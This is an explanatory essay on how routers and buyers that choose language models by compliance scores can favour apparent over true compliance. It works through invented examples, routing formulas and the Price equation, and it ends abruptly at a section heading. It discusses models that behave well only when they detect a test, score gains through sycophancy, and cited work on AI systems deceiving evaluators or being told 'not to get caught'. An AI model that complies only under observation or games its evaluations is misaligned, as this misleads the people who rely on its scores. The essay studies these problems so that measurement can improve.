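# When AI Models Are Chosen by Compliance Scores: Does Selection Favour Real or Apparent Compliance?

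## How scores decide which AI models get used

Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can usually choose among several models, and they increasingly choose by score. Tests measure how well each model does a job or follows a rule, and companies give more of the work to the models that score higher. These choices also affect later models, because developers build on what succeeded before. When many companies repeatedly apply the same scoring rule, they therefore shape the population of models, much as a breeder's choices shape a herd.

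In an invented example, an insurer uses two models, Alder and Birch, for customer service. Its most important rule is that they must never disclose a policyholder's details to anyone who has not passed an identity check. The insurer tests both models on the same 400 prompts and feeds the results to a router, software that chooses which model answers each request. This router always chooses the model with the higher rule-following score. Alder scores 94 percent and Birch 95, a difference of four prompts, so the router sends every request to Birch.

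Alder's developer trained it on transcripts of real service conversations, and in ordinary work Alder follows the rule 92 percent of the time. Birch's developer trained it on thousands of prompts much like those in the test, short messages in which a stranger asks outright for an address or a policy number. Birch almost always refuses these, but real customers rarely write that way. They paste in an email from a spouse, or ask for the address forty messages into a conversation about a burst pipe, and Birch breaks the rule much more often in such cases. Across all ordinary work, it follows the rule 80 percent of the time. If the rule applies to 10,000 requests a day, using Birch instead of Alder raises the number of daily breaches from 800 to 2,000.

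### Scores, compliance and the gap between them

True compliance, written t, is the share of ordinary deployment cases in which a model follows the stated rule: 0.92 for Alder and 0.80 for Birch. The compliance score, m, is the measured rate of rule-following that a router or buyer acts on, here 0.94 and 0.95. The display gap, g, is the score minus true compliance, so that

m = t + g.

Apparent compliance is rule-following that a model shows when someone is testing it but not in ordinary use. The display gap measures this, and it is 0.02 for Alder and 0.15 for Birch.

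The equation is true by definition, and g includes everything that makes a model's test result differ from its result at work. Part of this difference is luck. On a test of 400 prompts, a model with a long-run rate of 94 percent will quite often score at least a point above or below that, which is enough to reverse the order of Alder and Birch. The gap can also be negative, as when a tester fills the test with traps that customers rarely set. The value of t depends on the job as well as the model, so Birch might do better at a bank where customers write short messages.

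A large gap between m and t can arise without any intent to deceive, either by the developer or by anything inside the model. The simplest cause is a narrow test. A test made up of four hundred direct requests for an address gives little information about how a model handles indirect ones. Training on similar material widens the gap, because it raises m a good deal but raises t only to the extent that what the model learns carries over to other kinds of cases. A developer may do this without noticing, for instance by buying a data set that copies the style of a popular test.

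*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as developing rapidly in language models. If test prompts share a tell-tale feature, such as a tidy format or an implausible company name, training can tie careful behaviour to that feature. This can happen without the model planning to mislead anyone. Graders' mistakes can do similar damage. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) observes that people who try to reward true answers actually reward the answers they believe are true, so they train the model to reproduce their errors.

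Economists described the same problem in human workers decades ago. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces it to Steven Kerr's 1975 account of organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another, and to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result that strong incentive pay for one measurable task draws effort away from unmeasured tasks. AI adds to the problem because a model that games its score can be copied and used as the template for later models, unlike a salesman who games a bonus scheme.

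### Routers and buyers

Routing is the fast way to choose a model. When a request arrives, the router compares the models it can choose from, called the pool, using data such as price, speed, expected quality and a compliance score. It then sends the request to one of them, often within a fraction of a second. When the scores change, traffic can shift the same day.

Procurement is slower. A hospital group or a ministry publishes its requirements, suppliers send in evidence, and the buyer signs a contract that may run for years. Many such buyers set a procurement floor, the minimum evidence of compliance they require before considering a product. Unlike the insurer's router, a floor excludes models below the line and gives no further credit above it. Alder and Birch would both clear a floor of 90 percent, so the buyer would choose between them on price or something else. How much weight current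 routers and purchasing rules give to compliance is an empirical question.

Either way, the result shows up in a model's share, the fraction of traffic or contracts it holds. A model's fitness, w, is the factor by which its share grows or shrinks in one round of choosing. The term comes from biology and does not imply merit here. Only ratios of fitness matter, so multiplying every model's w by the same constant makes no difference. If Alder and Birch each began with half of the insurer's traffic, Birch's fitness in that round was 2 and Alder's was 0.

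### Three conditions for selection

The word "selection" is more than a metaphor here. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions, none of which involves genes, under which a population evolves by natural selection. Hendrycks applies them to AI, calling them variation, retention and differential fitness. The philosophers of biology Robert Brandon and Peter Godfrey-Smith list the same three, according to *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018).

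Models in a pool vary in both true compliance and display gap. This causes the difficulty, because the router responds only to the sum of the two. If every model had the same gap, ranking by score would be the same as ranking by true compliance.

The router and the buyer make some models spread more than others when they move share between them, and ordinary customers do the same. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* argues that a customer who liked one OpenAI model buys the next, so the company earns more and produces more of what sold, and in that sense the model reproduces. The post says this rewards usefulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it judges the pressure on AI models relatively benign, with a caveat about military buyers. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the reward for sycophancy, which is the consumer's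 version of a display gap because it pleases customers when they judge the model and may serve them badly afterwards.

Inheritance requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. People doubt this condition most because models do not have offspring, but developers build successors from an earlier model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its data, or the methods that produced it. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, data sets and training environments that worked. A product can also inherit from a rival's. Microsoft, for example, replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which now uses the technology underneath Google's Chrome.

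Without inheritance, the harm from the insurer's choice of Birch would end when the insurer stopped using Birch, but with it, the harm can continue in later models. Birch's developer has money, a successful approach to repeat and a large stock of test-like prompts, and will probably train the next Birch on those prompts. Alder's developer has an archive of real conversations but no customers. So under the three conditions, a scoring rule can change the population of models, but the conditions don't determine the direction of that change.

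### AI as an evolving population

Well before language models, Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted in *Artificial Life* that humans would design organisms that reproduce and evolve, under at least partly conscious control. Their best example at the time was the computer virus, though they conceded that viruses evolved mainly through programmers rewriting them, because random changes nearly always broke the code. They expected economic incentives to drive further evolution. At first, humans would modify the "genomes" of computer-based life for commercial purposes, much as car makers revise blueprints, and both humans and the artificial organisms would benefit.

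They called such evolution Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits acquired during life. He was wrong about animals, but his theory roughly describes AI products, because a developer who finds a fault in one version can fix it in the next. Developers can pass on a trick for passing a test just as quickly.

Hendrycks warns that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition wears down safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By this he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not it is intended. In an example similar to the insurer's problem, he supposes that some firms will replace the instruction not to break the law with an instruction not to get caught breaking it, and that agents given the weaker instruction will generally do better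 because they have more options. He also lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI product spread.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that Hendrycks was thinking of the wrong kind of evolution. Breeding meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but people with foresight direct it and can select for docility and obedience. In their view, the more that intelligent agents steer a process, the less it resembles the blind selection that produced wild animals. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without any human supervision.

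Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, drew a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry replied that ecosystem scenarios were further off than they supposed; in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that the outcome turns on which traits selection rewards and who decides which systems get copied. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his co-authors answered that breeding can go wrong too. Evaluation of complex systems is "phenotypic", meaning that it looks at outward behaviour, so it has limited power to find rare catastrophic failures.

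The insurer with its router is a breeder, since it picked the trait and set the test, and nothing has escaped anyone's control. But Boudry and Friederich's reassurance also requires a breeder who can tell the wanted trait from an imitation, and the insurer can't. Someone who breeds dogs for a calm temper lives with the dogs, while the insurer has seen only 400 answers. Müller and his co-authors worry about failures too rare to turn up in testing, but Birch fails in one ordinary case in five, and the test still misses these failures because it doesn't cover the cases where they occur.

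In 2026 several authors expressed the evolutionary argument mathematically. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing each program's descendants receive. This allocation is the measure of fitness. Fitness need not rise, since successive programs could design worse and worse descendants. But it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself.

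Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of genuine usefulness and successful deception of human evaluators, and finds that evolution selects for both. This sum has the same form as m = t + g, except that g also includes gaps not caused by deception. As a remedy, Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement. That may help when the task itself is what people want done. It would not have helped the insurer, whose 400-prompt test could be marked entirely by an objective program and still favour Birch.

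Brennan and colleagues study copies of an agent that must choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80 percent of generations and the conduct action in 20 percent, and that all copies face the same condition at once. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. An agent that always picks the task wins 80 percent of the time, and its whole lineage dies out the first time conduct pays. If a fraction p of the copies take the task action, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

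0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p),

which is greatest at p = 0.8. Each copy in that mixed lineage wins only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), yet the lineage outgrows all others. The exact match relies on all-or-nothing reproduction, and a router that merely trims a model's share is gentler than that. The more general lesson carries over better: the way of settling conflicts that persists is the one the selecting environment rewards, and a badly designed environment shapes agents as effectively as a good one.

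Eicher (2026) simulates populations of models that reproduce according to their test results. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that imperfect evaluation can favour apparent compliance even without deliberate deception.

An analyst can investigate in steps whether choosing models by a particular score raises true compliance (t) in the pool or mostly raises the display gap (g). The analyst first describes the scoring rule, including its selection strength, which is how steeply share rises with score. The next step uses the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary theory that separates the change due to some models gaining share from the change due to models differing from their predecessors. With it, the analyst checks whether models with higher t or higher g are gaining share, separates the effect of competition among developers from that of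 competition among one developer's own models, and then adds the effect of retraining on successors. It also helps to compare what a point of real compliance and a point of display each cost a developer, since developers will tend to raise scores through whichever is cheaper. Finally, the analyst checks a live pool for signs that the score rewards appearance and, if it does, changes the measurement, for example by using live audits, which check a random, unannounced sample of a model's work in ordinary deployment.

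## Finding out how strongly a score moves traffic and contracts

The insurer's rule simply gives every request to whichever of two models scores higher on 400 prompts. Real rules are usually harder to establish. An analyst has to find out which models are in the pool, how long a round lasts, which score the rule uses and how that score determines each model's share. The buyer's own account may be wrong on any of these.

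The pool of models that a router chooses from can change without any action by the customer. Microsoft's model router, which chooses a model for each prompt sent to the company's Foundry service, lets customers restrict it to an approved subset. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who don't restrict it receive pool updates unless they opt out, and that most teams will not have changed the setting.

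A round is the time between one use of the scores and the next, so it is far shorter for a router than for a ministry. If a buyer collects extensive compliance evidence but awards the contract on price, then price is the score, and the evidence only determines who may bid.

### Four ways of turning score into share

Let sᵢ be model i's share before a round and sᵢ′ its share afterwards. Then

sᵢ′ = sᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ,

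and rules differ in how they set the fitness w. The table applies four rules, one of them at two strengths, to the invented insurer. Alder scores 0.94 and Birch 0.95, each starts with half the traffic, and the privacy rule applies to 10,000 requests a day.

| Rule | Fitness of model i | Birch's new share | Breaches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at 0.90 | 1 if mᵢ ≥ 0.90, otherwise 0 | 50% | 1,400 |
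| Proportional to score | mᵢ | 50.3% | 1,403 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | exp(βmᵢ) | 52.5% | 1,430 |
| Softmax, β = 100 | exp(βmᵢ) | 73.1% | 1,677 |
| Everything to the top scorer | 1 for the highest mᵢ, otherwise 0 | 100% | 2,000 |

Sharing in proportion to score barely favours higher scorers when every model scores in the nineties. Softmax is the most useful of the four rules for analysis because its parameter β is the selection strength. At β = 0, scores have no effect, and as β grows, the rule approaches giving everything to the top scorer. At β = 100, a lead of one percentage point multiplies a model's odds of being chosen over its rival by about 2.7.

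Mild selection adds up if each round starts from the previous round's shares. With β = 10 and unchanged scores, Birch would then hold 88 percent of the traffic after twenty rounds. If the router instead calculates shares afresh each round, Birch would stay at 52.5 percent, so the analyst needs to know which method the router uses.

When nobody publishes the formula, β can still be estimated from how shares respond:

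β = [ln(sᵢ′/sⱼ′) − ln(sᵢ/sⱼ)] / (mᵢ − mⱼ).

Suppose two models with equal traffic receive compliance scores one point apart, and their shares move to 55 and 45 percent. Then β is about 20, provided nothing else changed that week. Prices usually change and new models are usually released, so a reliable estimate has to account for both.

### What commercial routers act on

Microsoft's default setting, called Balanced, combines two of these rules. Microsoft says the router narrows the choice to models whose predicted quality for a prompt is within a small range of the best, for example 1 to 2 percent, and picks the most cost-effective. The pass mark therefore rises with the best model, and price decides among the models that pass. Quality mode always picks the model with the highest predicted quality, and Cost mode allows slightly worse answers to save money. Compliance comes in before routing.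 Microsoft advises customers to have their security team approve a list of models and use it as a "compliance gate", so a model already on the list gains no traffic by complying better.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that offers more than 400 models through one interface. When several companies host the same model, its default rule sets aside hosts with recent outages and weights the cheapest of the rest by the inverse square of price. In OpenRouter's example, a host charging $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is nine times as likely to get the request as one charging $3. Commercial rules are rarely stated this exactly, and this one is a softmax on the logarithm of price with a strength of 2.

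Customers choose the model separately, either by naming one or by leaving the choice to the Auto router, which OpenRouter rebuilt in August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*, the router sorts each prompt into one of about thirty task types, looks up which models customers spent money on for that task over the past seven days, and picks among the leaders within the customer's price band. This score measures popularity, so compliance affects it only as far as paying customers noticed compliance and moved their money. If the router's own traffic counts towards the rankings, a model's lead will partly sustain itself. A product description, OpenRouter's *Auto Router*, instead lists task difficulty, benchmark results, live prices and savings from reusing earlier prompts. Neither account includes a compliance score, though the router respects customers'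 privacy settings and guardrails.

Much academic work has the same two-part objective. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses a model at each turn of a conversation by predicted quality minus a weighted cost. It also identifies a reason to stay with the current model. Rereading the conversation costs less with a model that has already processed it ($0.30 per million tokens instead of $3.00 in the Claude Sonnet prices the paper cites), so switching to a model with a lower list price can cost more.

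When a provider routes between its own models, it also has to consider users leaving. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses a provider that chooses between a standard model and a slower reasoning model to minimise computing costs plus the expected loss from users who give up. A rule breach affects this calculation only if it drives the user away, so giving a caller someone else's address may not count, because the caller may be satisfied.

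### SCRouter: giving security its own weight

In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present SCRouter, a router that takes safety into account when choosing among models already in the pool. They distinguish utility, meaning a correct and useful answer, from security, meaning that the model refuses harmful requests and resists malicious instructions. The twelve models they tested ranked quite differently on the two. Foundation-Sec-8B came first on security but ninth on utility, while Qwen3.5-27B came ninth on security but fourth on utility.

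SCRouter chooses a model and a limit on the length of its answer, which gives 144 combinations of twelve models and twelve limits. It works from the text of the query, a price list and the operator's setting for how much cost matters. A small classifier first estimates r, the probability that the query is security-sensitive. For every combination, the router then predicts whether the answer will finish within the limit, how many tokens it will use, and how it will do on utility and on security. It combines the last two as

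Q = (1 − r) × utility + r × security,

and picks the combination with the highest value of (1 − μ)Q − μC, where C is the expected cost and μ the operator's setting. The length limit matters because a safe answer is often a short refusal. One coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was most secure at 120 tokens, where its utility was only 40.5 percent. Its utility reached 79.4 percent at about 4,000 tokens.

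The researchers scored each router by how much of the gap between random and perfect model choice it closed, across a range of costs. On a benchmark of 38,869 queries, SCRouter closed 60.9 percent of the gap and the best existing router closed 48.0 percent. Most of the gain was in security, which rose from 39.1 to 72.0 percent, while utility rose from 49.4 to 52.9 percent. Replacing SCRouter's separate predictors of utility and security with a single predictor lowered its overall score by 11 points. Perfect choice spread the queries over many of the models, whereas safety routers often settle on one.

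Performance fell on queries from unfamiliar sources, where the same version of SCRouter covered 47.3 percent of the distance on security and the rival router did almost no better than chance. The classifier had recognised 99.6 percent of security queries from familiar sources, but only 74.2 percent of the new ones. SCRouter treats the security queries it misses as ordinary ones and chooses a model for them mainly on usefulness. The insurer's hard cases could easily be among the missed queries, since a message about a burst pipe with a spouse's email pasted into it does not look like an attack. The security results are also benchmark scores. In the notation used here, SCRouter acts on m, and the experiment does not measure t.

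### An auction in which providers predict their own success

SCRouter has to predict how every model will perform, and someone must collect data on each new one. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers make the predictions instead, since they presumably know their models better. In a reverse auction, sellers compete to serve one buyer. Each provider reports its cost, c, and the probability, p, that the buyer will accept its answer. If an acceptable answer is worth V, the bid is Vp − c, and the highest positive bid wins the query. The winner receives V − H if the buyer's evaluator accepts the answer and pays H if the evaluator rejects it, where H is the runner-up's bid, or zero if that bid is negative.

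The payment rule gives providers a reason to bid honestly. A provider's report affects whether it wins but not what it earns after winning, because H comes from another provider's bid and acceptance depends on the answer. The provider therefore wants to win exactly when its true expected surplus exceeds H, and an honest bid achieves that.

For example, in the paper's simulation with V = 20, the two strongest sellers have expected surpluses of 5.25 and 4.81. If both are honest, the stronger one wins and expects to earn 5.25 − 4.81 = 0.44. If the weaker one exaggerates and wins, H rises to 5.25 and the weaker seller expects to lose 0.44. Bidding too low only forfeits queries that would have been profitable. The proof assumes that a provider learns nothing new from rivals' bids about how the evaluator will judge its answer. If it does learn something, the possible gain from misreporting grows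 in proportion to how much it learns.

For compliance, the weak point is the evaluator. Chen and colleagues state that a provider bids on the chance of acceptance, because nobody observes true success during the auction. If the insurer's evaluator caught only the kinds of breach that its 400-prompt test catches, an honest bid for Birch would put p at about 95 percent, and Birch would beat an equally expensive Alder. The auction makes sellers truthful about m. The researchers prove a limit on the welfare lost to errors, and that limit rises with the evaluator's error. In tests on six existing benchmarks, their auction balanced cost and quality better than five other routing methods, but acceptance meant a correct answer, and predictors trained by the researchers stood in for the providers. How real companies would bid on compliance remains untested.

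### Routing by the severity of failure

SCRouter's r measures the chance that a query is security-sensitive, not the damage a bad answer would do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that routing should account for both. They imagine an assistant that receives three requests: to rewrite a meeting note, to look up a supplier's current return policy, and to carry out an action on a customer's account. A bad rewrite of the note takes somebody a minute to fix, while a mistake on the account may cause an unauthorised transaction. An accuracy figure that averages the two hides this difference, so a router that predicts average quality well can still send the dangerous cases to the cheap model.

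With everything measured in money, their objective is

net value = U − (running, retry and review costs) − Σₖ pₖLₖ,

where U is the value of correctly completed work, pₖ is the probability of failure type k and Lₖ is the damage it does. Some harms have no defensible price, and among these they include disclosure of sensitive personal data. Such harms stay out of the sum. The operator sets a maximum probability for each one and rejects any system that exceeds it, however cheap or useful it may be.

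The argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but it is partly persuasive on the insurer's problem. If the insurer allowed breaches in at most 10 percent of relevant requests, Alder's true rate of 8 percent would pass and Birch's 20 percent would fail. But the insurer sees only the measured rates, 6 percent for Alder and 5 percent for Birch, so both pass. Knowing how severe a breach would be helps a buyer decide where measurement matters most, but it doesn't improve the measurement. Abbas and colleagues also warn that an operator who sets its own limits benefits from setting them loosely. They therefore want outsiders involved and the limits published.

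### Floors and rankings in purchasing

A maximum failure rate is equivalent to a minimum score for procurement. With such a floor, a higher score helps a model only if it takes the model from below the minimum to above it, whereas a softmax ranking multiplies fitness by the same factor for each extra point, whether the score rises from 80 to 81 percent or from 98 to 99.

*ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) derives the best achievable design for a buyer who wants the most value for money subject to minimum standards. In that design, some qualities are exactly at the compliance minimum, some are as high as technology permits, and the rest are in between, depending on what they cost. If users don't value compliance for its own sake, the buyer has no reason to pay for more than the minimum.

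One advantage of a floor is that it removes the incentive for display once a model has passed, though it also removes the incentive for improvement. A ranking keeps rewarding both, since both raise m.

Luck matters a great deal when a model's true compliance rate is close to the minimum score. Suppose a buyer requires 90 percent on 400 prompts. A model with a long-run rate of 88 percent will pass about one time in eight. If its developer may retake the test with fresh prompts and submit the best of five results, the chance of passing is nearly even. An analyst describing a minimum score should therefore record who runs the test and how many attempts are allowed.

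Public rules can also set conditions for eligibility without giving suppliers extra credit for exceeding them. Under the European Union's AI Act, which phases in its duties over several years, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. It also directed them to make vendors pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract over a breach.

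To estimate how strongly compliance affects who wins contracts, an analyst would need both winning and losing bids, with each bidder's price and evidence of compliance. Legal texts can't show how often suppliers lose contracts over compliance, and traffic data can't replace bid data because they leave out large negotiated contracts.

### How fast users switch, and what for

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, whose customers can change model by editing one line of code. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed every model version sold there from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of what it lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held more than 80 percent of paid revenue in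 early 2025, lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. A leading version's share of usage halved in nine weeks in programming, 22 weeks in legal work and 38 weeks in health, but didn't fall in translation.

These economists also estimated a softmax in which share depends on capability and price. A one-standard-deviation advantage in benchmark capability multiplied a version's share by about fifteen. Their price coefficient of 0.69 implies that halving the price multiplied share by about 1.6. They warn that this may understate the effect of price, since expensive models may have strengths that the data don't capture. β would have to be about 27 for a ten-point lead in compliance score to move share as much as that capability advantage.

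We can't tell from these estimates whether it is anywhere near that, because the equation has terms for speed and the amount of text a model can handle, among other things, but none for compliance. If customers do reward models that follow rules, the capability estimate may include that effect, as the economists acknowledge it may for unmeasured reliability. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, suggests that customers will pay more for a model with "a trust advantage", but it infers this from heavy use of expensive models, which were also the more capable ones.

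Price seems to matter more when capabilities are close. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models with roughly 90 percent of their performance. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23 percent of the traffic, although their absolute use had grown. The two traffic shares cover slightly different groups of models, but that difference is too small to explain the shift.

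Other data suggest more inertia. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one. An application that uses one model at a time could still replace it often, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones appeared. Large firms that have tested and approved a model probably switch even more slowly.

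There is little evidence about selection on compliance itself. Selection on capability is strong among customers who can switch easily, and selection on price is weaker but clear. The commercial routers described here either exclude models that fail a compliance requirement or leave compliance to the customer, so they don't directly select on it among the models that remain. Customers may also select on compliance themselves, but no study here measures how strongly. Compliance in the pool can still change quickly if the models that win on capability and price happen to follow rules better or worse than the ones they displace.

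## Using the Price equation to see what a score favours

Once an analyst knows how a rule turns scores into shares, the Price equation can be used to work out how the change in shares affects average true compliance. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) applied the equation mainly to gene frequencies but pointed out that it also works outside genetics. For example, if students' chances of finishing a course depend on their IQ, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start and those who finish. Price published a more general version in 1972 that also covers selection among groups.

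### From shares to the equation

Average true compliance in a pool is the mean of the models' true compliance, weighted by share: t̄ = Σ sᵢtᵢ. A round of selection changes the shares to sᵢ′. Each model's true compliance may also change, to tᵢ′. The change in the average is therefore

Δt̄ = Σ sᵢ′tᵢ′ − Σ sᵢtᵢ.

Subtracting and adding Σ sᵢ′tᵢ splits this into two parts:

Δt̄ = Σ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)tᵢ + Σ sᵢ′(tᵢ′ − tᵢ).

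The left-hand sum is the selection term, because it holds each model's behaviour fixed and counts only changes in share. The right-hand sum is the transmission term, which counts changes in behaviour, weighted by the new shares.

With average fitness written as w̄, the formula for a model's new share is sᵢ′ = sᵢwᵢ/w̄. Putting this into the selection term gives Σ sᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)tᵢ, which is the covariance of fitness and true compliance divided by w̄. Multiplying through by w̄ gives the Price equation in its usual form:

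w̄Δt̄ = Cov(w, t) + E(wΔt).

Here Cov(w, t) is Σ sᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(tᵢ − t̄). It is positive if models that follow the rule more than average tend to gain share, and negative if they tend to lose it. E means an average weighted by the old shares, and Δt is the change in each model's true compliance.

*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the two terms with a shopper choosing among three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. If the shopper takes the best apple, average quality rises by 0.4, all of it through selection. If the shopper first squeezes every apple, lowering each one's quality by 0.05, the average rises by only 0.35. The selection term is still 0.4, and the transmission term is −0.05.

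The label i always refers to the original model. If a developer replaces Alder with a retrained version, the new version's true compliance is Alder's tᵢ′, however different the two models are. The transmission term also includes every other cause of change, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this means literally everything, including a lightning strike. If customers started writing longer messages and all the models broke the rule more often as a result, the transmission term would include that change too.

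For now, assume that the models and their work stay the same, so that the transmission term is zero.

### When true compliance rises and when the display gap does

Take the rule that gives each model a fitness proportional to its score, so that w = m = t + g. The covariance of t + g with t is the variance of t plus the covariance of t and g. The average change in true compliance is therefore

Δt̄ = [Var(t) + Cov(t, g)] / m̄,

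and the same reasoning for the display gap gives

Δḡ = [Var(g) + Cov(t, g)] / m̄.

True compliance rises when Var(t) + Cov(t, g) is positive, and the display gap rises when Var(g) + Cov(t, g) is positive.

Var(t) measures how much the models differ in true compliance. The more they differ, the more a score that partly reflects true compliance can favour the better ones. Cov(t, g) measures whether models with higher true compliance also tend to have larger display gaps. It will often be negative, because a developer whose model already follows the rule has less reason to train it on test-like prompts, and a model that complies 98 percent of the time can't have a gap above two points. When the covariance is negative, less compliant models tend to have larger display gaps, which partly make up for their poor compliance in the scores and so weaken selection for true compliance.

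The condition depends on how much larger the display gap tends to be in models with one point less true compliance. If it is less than one point larger, true compliance rises, because the more compliant models still score higher on the whole. If it is more than one point larger, the less compliant models score higher and true compliance falls. This can happen only if display gaps vary more across the pool than true compliance does.

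The insurer's two models, Alder and Birch, meet that description. They differ by 12 points in true compliance and by 13 points in display gap, in the opposite direction. With equal shares, Var(t) is 0.0036 and Cov(t, g) is −0.0039, so true compliance falls by 0.0003 in one proportional round. This fall causes the three extra breaches a day under the proportional rule (1,403 instead of 1,400).

The two changes add up to Var(m)/m̄, which can't be negative. As long as the models' scores differ, the average score in the pool rises in every proportional round, whatever happens to true compliance. A buyer who watches only the average score will see improvement even if true compliance is falling.

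### One round with four invented models

We can follow both quantities over time in a slightly larger invented pool of four models, each starting with a quarter of the traffic.

| Invented model | True compliance (t) | Display gap (g) | Score (m) | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 26.5% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 25.0% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 27.9% |
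| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 20.6% |

A is the most compliant, and its score exactly matches its actual compliance. C breaks the rule in three cases out of ten but has the highest score, as a model might after long training on test-like prompts. D is openly non-compliant, since it does badly even on the test.

At the start, average true compliance is 0.75, the average gap is 0.10 and the average score is 0.85. Var(t) is 0.0125, Var(g) is 0.00875 and Cov(t, g) is −0.00625. In one proportional round,

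Δt̄ = (0.0125 − 0.00625) / 0.85 = 0.0074

Δḡ = (0.00875 − 0.00625) / 0.85 = 0.0029.

The average score rises by 0.0103, and about 71 percent of this gain comes from higher true compliance. In this pool, a model with one point less true compliance has, on average, a gap only half a point larger. A buyer who audited the traffic after one round would find that true compliance had risen, but by less than the average score.

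### What happens when the rounds repeat

Now suppose that each round starts from the shares left by the previous one and that nothing else changes.

| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D | Mean t | Mean g | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.7500 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 26.5% | 25.0% | 27.9% | 20.6% | 0.7574 | 0.103 | 0.860 |
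| 7 | 30.3% | 20.3% | 44.2% | 5.2% | 0.7756 | 0.126 | 0.902 |
| 22 | 21.9% | 6.2% | 71.8% | 0.1% | 0.7499 | 0.183 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.7129 | 0.234 | 0.947 |

Average true compliance rises to about 0.776 by about round 7, drops below its starting value in round 22 and then falls towards 0.70. The average score rises throughout, towards 0.95.

The early improvement comes mainly from D losing traffic. D has the lowest score and the lowest true compliance, so moving its traffic to almost any other model helps. By round 7 D has only 5 percent of the traffic, so removing the rest would gain little. A also gains share at first, because its score of 0.90 is above the pool's average. The average passes 0.90 in round 7, and A loses share from then on. The main competition for traffic is then between A and C, and C's share relative to A's grows by 5.6 percent each round because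 C's score is 0.95 and A's is 0.90.

The variances show the same reversal. After seven rounds, Var(t) has fallen from 0.0125 to 0.0089, and Cov(t, g) has moved from −0.0063 to −0.0090. Their sum is now just below zero, so true compliance starts to fall. D is nearly gone, and the models that still have traffic differ more in display than in real compliance.

How long this takes depends on how often the buyer updates its choice. Twenty-two rounds take about three weeks for a router that updates its shares daily, and 66 years for a ministry that awards a new contract every three years. A router that calculates shares from scratch each time would keep average true compliance at 0.757.

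Stronger selection has much the same effect as more rounds. After n proportional rounds, each model's share is proportional to mⁿ, as if the router had used mⁿ as the fitness in a single round. A softmax with β = 100, applied once to the starting pool, gives C 99 percent of the traffic and lowers average true compliance to 0.701, so the good early phase never appears. The two variance conditions hold exactly when fitness is proportional to the score and approximately when β is small. In other cases, such as a strong softmax, an analyst has to calculate Cov(w, t) directly.

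A trial could easily mislead a buyer. If the buyer tests the proportional rule for seven rounds and audits the results honestly, it will find that true compliance has risen by 2.6 points. It may then adopt the rule permanently, even though the improvement ends at that point.

### Comparing a pass mark with taking the top scorer

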